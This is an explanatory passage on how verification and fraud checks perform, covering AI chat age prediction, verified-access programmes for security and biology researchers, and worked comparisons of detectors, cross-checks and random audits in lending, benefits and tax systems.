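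How a service combines its checks matters as much as how good each one is. Suppose a service has three checks, each of which wrongly rejects 5% of adults and wrongly accepts 5% of children, and their errors are unrelated. If users have to pass all three, almost no children get in, but 14% of adults are rejected. If passing any one is enough, almost every adult gets in, but so do 14% of the children who try all three.

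### How many children still get through

Test results can't show how many children get past the checks on real websites. Australia's ban took effect on 10 December 2025, and in January 2026 the government said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure covers only the accounts the platforms found, so it can't be used to work out how many they missed.

Surveys come closer to measuring how often age checks fail. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, published one in March 2026. About seven in ten parents whose children had held accounts on the main platforms before the ban said the children still had one. Parents may not know about every account, so the true share could be higher. But the figure is not the error rate of any particular check, because a platform may never have asked some of these children to prove their age.

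### Age prediction in AI chat services

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software estimates a user's age from how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. If it classifies the user as probably under 18, or can't determine their age, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. An adult who is wrongly restricted can regain full access by passing a selfie check.

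Most users have to do little under this arrangement, since the company already has the data. But adults and teenagers can be hard to tell apart because they can use a chatbot in much the same way. OpenAI's announcement gave no error rates, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors and the system misses 12 of them. If it also misjudges 5% of the 900 adults, it restricts 88 minors and 45 adults. The selfie check lets those adults recover their access, but the restricted minors can try it too. If 30 of them do and it wrongly accepts 15%, four or five more get through. A way to correct false flags is still worth having, but the company has to count the people who misuse it when measuring how well the whole system works.

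### Professionals who ask for fuller access

AI companies also limit help with hacking and dangerous biology, which hinders people who defend computer networks or study diseases. Anyone can tell a chatbot that they are a security researcher, but that is no better evidence than a typed birth date. So companies have set up programmes that give fuller access to people whose claims they have checked.

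In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals verify their identity and companies can apply for whole teams. In April Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program for people who look for software flaws or test a client's defences with permission. The same month, OpenAI offered a model for biology research to approved organizations in the United States. It considered each organization's research purpose and safety oversight as well as its identity.

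An applicant to these programmes makes claims about who they are, what work they do and how they will use the model. An identity document can support only the first. An employer can confirm the second, but many security researchers work alone, and the profession has no public register like the ones for doctors. No record exists for the third, because it concerns the future. A real researcher with a real employer can still misuse the access or lose control of the account to someone else.

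The launch announcements included no figures for how many false applicants the companies accepted or how many genuine ones they refused. The closest published evidence is the government test of document checkers, which covers only the first claim. Its results suggest that some false applicants would pass any programme that relies mainly on identity documents.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 50 of them intend harm. A check that stops 90% of those 50 and wrongly refuses 5% of the others lets in 5 dangerous people and turns away about 500 honest ones. A company can't judge the check by these error rates alone, because admitting those 5 people would hardly matter if the check protected adult content, but admitting even one could be too many if it protected help with a biological weapon.

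Verification is also useful even when a company misjudges a user's intentions. Once the company knows who holds an account, it can watch how they use the model, withdraw access and report serious misuse to the police. As with an audit, this prospect may deter people with something to lose, but it will do little to deter someone who got in under another person's name.

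## The defences compared on one population

A lender that wants to stop people from overstating their income could buy a detector, audit some applications, compare stated incomes with payroll records, or combine these methods. To choose, it needs to know how well each would work on the same applicants and how the results would change once those applicants adapted.

### What a fair comparison has to measure

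The most important measure of a check is how many false reports still succeed. The number of liars it catches is a poor substitute, because a check that catches 1,000 may miss 10,000. The lender also has to count the honest people the check flags and consider what happens to them, since a day's delay does less harm than a refusal.

The cost per case includes paying staff to follow up each flag. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gets an alert when payroll data suggest that someone receiving a carer's benefit has earned too much. It has investigated only about half of these alerts a year since 2020–21, according to *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. A tax audit can also change what people pay in later years. In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (2025), Lacoste and Farooq therefore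 choose which taxpayers to audit in Pakistan by weighing the money an audit recovers, its effect on later payments and its cost.

Coverage is the share of applicants a check can judge. Britain's education department compared more than 250,000 apprenticeships with payroll records and could not confirm 7% of them. According to the National Audit Office, the department did not yet know whether mismatched data or false claims had caused this.

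The comparison also has to continue after applicants adapt. This is the hardest part to measure, because there is no record of the lies applicants decide not to tell. Officials told the NAO that they find it especially difficult to estimate how much fraud they have prevented.

### Why published figures can't be ranked

Published figures often count different things. The best detector of feigned depression classified 96% of 27 volunteers correctly, while the 55% misreporting rate for American income subject to little third-party reporting is a percentage of dollars.

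Studies also differ in how they decide that a report is false. Sweden compensates employers with high sick-pay costs, and a risk profile selects some of their claims for staff to review. Staff reject most of these claims, but *Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023) found that they did so most often because the employer had not answered a request for more information. An agency that counts every rejected claim as a false one will think its profile is accurate even if many of the claims were true.

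Checks that target suspicious cases find a higher rate of cheating than there is in the whole population. Italy chooses which taxpayers to audit based on risk, so *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019) has to correct for this before estimating evasion among all taxpayers.

Even a sound result may not carry over to another setting. The UK's Government Digital Service extrapolated from the savings of one DWP project to estimate that data analysis could save £6 billion a year in fraud and error across government. The NAO advises caution, partly because the estimate leaves out the cost of achieving those savings.

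### Ten thousand loan applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and 1,000 of them overstate their income by enough to get it. An audit always establishes the truth and costs $100. The detector and the cross-check each cost $1 per application.

The detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 800 liars and 450 honest people. If the lender refuses everyone flagged, it turns away the 450 honest people along with the liars. If it audits them instead, it catches the same 800 liars and clears the 450 honest people, but has to carry out 1,250 audits. The detector misses another 200 liars, who get their loans in both cases.

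Randomly auditing 10% of applicants takes almost as many audits but catches only 100 liars. It can deter the rest only if the fine is at least nine times the value of acceptance.

For the cross-check, suppose that payroll records cover 70% of both the liars and the honest applicants. The check catches every lie about covered income and wrongly flags 2% of the honest people it covers. It therefore finds 700 liars and flags 126 honest people. Its seller could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 100% for applicants with a record, but the 300 liars without a record get through.

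The lender could combine the two by using the cross-check wherever there is a record and running the detector on the other 3,000 applicants. In that group, the detector flags 240 of the 300 liars and 135 of the 2,700 honest people. The lender then needs 1,201 audits in total and misses 60 liars. The detector alone needs slightly more audits and misses more than three times as many liars.

It would be a mistake to run both checks on everyone and audit anybody either one flags. If the checks' errors are unrelated, this would catch the same 940 liars but audit 570 honest people instead of 261.

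The table gives the results if the lender audits everyone a check flags. It also shows what happens if only 200 people lie, and if 1,000 people lie after learning how to avoid the checks.

| Situation | Defence | False reports that succeed | Honest people audited | Total audits | Cost per liar caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lie | Random audits | 900 | 900 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 lie | Detector | 200 | 450 | 1,250 | $169 |
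| 1,000 lie | Cross-check | 300 | 126 | 826 | $132 |
| 1,000 lie | Cross-check, then detector | 60 | 261 | 1,201 | $142 |
| 200 lie | Random audits | 180 | 980 | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| 200 lie | Detector | 40 | 490 | 650 | $469 |
| 200 lie | Cross-check | 60 | 137 | 277 | $269 |
| 200 lie | Cross-check, then detector | 12 | 284 | 472 | $320 |
| 1,000 lie and adapt | Random audits | 900 | 900 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
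| 1,000 lie and adapt | Detector | 600 | 450 | 850 | $238 |
| 1,000 lie and adapt | Cross-check | 1,000 | 126 | 126 | Nobody caught |
| 1,000 lie and adapt | Cross-check, then detector | 600 | 261 | 661 | $200 |

### When fewer people lie

The detector flags 160 of the 200 liars, but it also flags 490 honest people, so only about a quarter of its flags are correct. Half of the cross-check's flags are correct, because it flags fewer honest people.

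The average cost of the combined defence does not show how much its second step, the detector, costs. Adding the detector to the cross-check costs about $169 for each extra liar caught when 1,000 people lie, and $469 when 200 do. If a loan to a liar costs the lender $300 on average, the detector is worth adding only in the first case, even though it works equally well in both.

### When liars adapt

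In the last four rows, liars have learned to avoid the detector, which catches 40% of them instead of 80%. They have also stopped overstating their wages and instead claim cash earnings that no record covers. The cross-check catches none of them but still flags 126 honest applicants. The combined defence misses as many liars as the detector alone, although it flags fewer honest applicants.

Random audits catch as many liars as before, since changing an answer doesn't affect an applicant's chance of being audited. Audits of flagged applicants deter lying less than before. When a liar has an 80% chance of being audited, a fine of a quarter of the value of acceptance is enough to deter them. At 40%, the fine has to be one and a half times that value.

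These rows are close to the worst case for the cross-check. Someone with a full-time job may struggle to invent a believable cash business. If 350 of the 700 people with payroll records gave up lying, the cross-check would prevent 350 false reports without catching anyone. A lender that counted only the lies it caught might cancel it.

### Targeted and random checks on benefits

Few real studies test two or more defences on the same kind of cases, and fewer still measure everything in the table. *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026), a study of property tax in Senegal, likewise finds a lack of evidence on how algorithmic decisions perform on accuracy, equity and public acceptance together.

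One of the largest comparisons comes from Sweden, where parents who stay at home with a sick child can claim a daily benefit. The Social Insurance Agency checks some claims with employers and nurseries. *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (Arnek and Lovén, 2018) reports that random checks found mistakes in 31–35% of applications from 2015 to 2017. Checks based on a risk profile found mistakes in the claims of 64–70% of the people checked from 2014 to 2017, which makes the profile look twice as good at finding them.

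But the first figure counts applications and the second counts people. Until late 2016, a targeted check covered all of a person's applications from the previous three months, about five on average. If a third of applications contain a mistake, and the mistakes are unrelated, 87% of people with five applications will have made at least one. Mistakes probably cluster in the same families, so the real share would be lower. Even so, the agency might have found mistakes almost as often by choosing people at random and checking five applications from each.

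Comparing the money saved per application is fairer. In 2017 the agency stopped about 500 kronor in wrong payments for each application it chose at random, and about 1,400 kronor for each one it chose with the profile. The ratio of nearly three to one is rough, because the tables in Arnek and Lovén's report give different figures for some of the underlying counts.

Better targeting did not make up for doing far fewer checks. The agency checked 93,150 applications in 2013, all chosen at random, and fewer than 20,000 in 2017, nearly all chosen using the profile. From the random checks, Arnek and Lovén estimate that wrong payments came to 898 million kronor in 2017. Checks before payment stopped about 33 million, or less than 4% of that. Arnek and Lovén also think the fall in random checks probably weakened deterrence. They could not tell how many of the errors were deliberate.

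Lighthouse Reports (2024), a group of investigative journalists, analysed data on more than 6,000 people whom the Swedish profile flagged in 2017. Among people who had done nothing wrong, women, migrants, low earners and people without a university education were more likely to come under suspicion. The official in charge of the system replied that, because a human makes the final decision, being investigated is not a disadvantage. But families may have to wait for their money during the investigation.

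Britain has a better-designed comparison. People who apply for Universal Credit, the main benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A model flags risky requests, and staff review them along with a random sample of requests it didn't flag. Staff don't know which requests were flagged, so the flag can't influence their decisions. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that, in 2024–25, flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a random comparison group.

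The share of flagged people who are honest depends on how common fraud is, as well as on that ratio. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, about 94% of the flagged people would be honest. If 20% were fraudulent, the figure would be 42%. DWP publishes neither rate, but reports that honest people who were flagged typically waited one extra day. People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, and their flags were 42% less likely to be correct. DWP plans to retrain the model.

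The model may cost more than it saves. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts the direct savings at about £1.6 million a year at most, and DWP has not disclosed the model's cost. DWP says that its wider improvements have indirectly prevented much more fraud.

A larger DWP programme uses risk scores to choose existing claims for staff to review. NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that by March 2025 the programme had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million. That is about £500 per claim reviewed, before deducting the pay of the roughly 6,000 staff who did the reviews.

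### Algorithms and human investigators

A risk score that beats random selection may still do no better than an experienced official. Amsterdam tested a model against the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find a problem in a larger share of them. When it used the model instead of the caseworkers from June to August 2023, the number of investigations rose and that share barely changed, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city abandoned the model that November.

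Base rates probably explain part of the failure. More than half of the past cases used to train the model were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 80% of applications with a problem and 20% of those without one. If half of all applications have a problem, 80% of its flags are right. If only 7% do, 23% of its flags are right, and it sends almost a quarter of all applicants to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would have fixed this.

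The city had also adjusted the model because it wrongly flagged too many people with non-Western nationalities. The adjustment worked when tested on older applications, but in the live trial the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than other applicants. The earlier test had therefore not shown which group would be wrongly flagged more often in use.

Senegal ran an experiment in which inspectors chose half of its annual tax audits and a simple risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. Inspectors may have been keener to pursue the cases they had chosen themselves, which would explain part of the difference.

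The researchers calculated that a machine-learning model would have only moderately increased the amount of evasion detected. They think the inspectors' expertise and gaps in the data explain this. A tax authority with better data or less experienced inspectors might therefore get a different result.

### Documents for everyone, or for more people

The US Department of Agriculture tested two ways of checking families who apply for free or cheaper school meals. Families normally state their income without proof, and schools check a small sample later. The test ran for three years in 12 school districts. Some districts asked every family for documents at the start, and the others extended the later checks if at least a quarter of the first sample lost some or all of their benefit. Researchers compared these districts with similar ones that kept the usual process, and interviewed about 3,000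 households.

According to results USDA published in 2004, neither method measurably reduced wrong approvals. But fewer eligible children got the meals in districts that used these methods, and some of the differences were statistically significant. Asking more families for proof therefore deterred some of the people the programme was meant to help.

The usual process already approved fewer than 10% of ineligible students, so there was little cheating to deter. About 18% of the students receiving free meals were still not entitled to them. Both figures can be true because most students are ineligible. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 students are eligible and 1,800 of them get free meals. If 5% of the other 8,000 also get them, that adds 400 ineligible students, who make up 18% of the 2,200 recipients.

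### A second detector in insurance

A large British insurer tested Clearspeed, software that analyses how people sound when they answer yes-or-no questions by phone. The insurer told NAO that 17 of 100 sampled claims that its existing checks had not flagged turned out to be fraudulent.

If the insurer chose those 100 claims at random, its existing checks were probably missing fraud in 11–26% of the claims they passed. If Clearspeed chose them, 83% of the claims it picked were not found to be fraudulent. NAO's account fits either reading. The insurer said the software had saved it money and that customers had not complained.

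Comparable tests in lending are hard to find, and the lender that Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study exists only in a mathematical model.

### Keeping some checks random

Random checks catch few liars, but they are the only checks in the table that can show what the others miss. When Sweden moved to targeted checks, it kept some random ones to estimate how common mistakes were and to improve the risk profile. GAO reports that the American tax authority, by contrast, has not fully evaluated the models it uses to choose high-income returns for audit, so it may be auditing honest people unnecessarily.

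*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) uses American tax audit data to compare ways of combining these two goals. One method selects a fixed share of audits at random and uses the rest on the returns with the highest predicted value. It recovered significantly more money when a program predicted how much tax each audit would bring in than when a simpler program predicted only whether the amount would exceed $200. The simpler program roughly imitated part of the tax authority's own method.

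Predicting the amount can lead to very different choices from predicting whether it will exceed $200. One return might have a 90% chance of yielding $300, and another a 30% chance of yielding $10,000. The first is more likely to exceed $200, but it is worth only $270 on average, while the second is worth $3,000.

The program also chose better when it learned from ordinary audits as well as random ones. But ordinary audits reflect past suspicions, so the paper warns that using them could make existing biases worse.

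The lender with 10,000 applicants could use random audits in the same way. Suppose it audits everyone the detector flags, plus 400 randomly chosen people it passed. When 1,000 people lie, the extra audits find about 9 liars before the liars adapt and about 26 afterwards. Without these audits, the lender would see only that the number of flags had fallen from 1,250 to 850, and might conclude that fewer people were lying.
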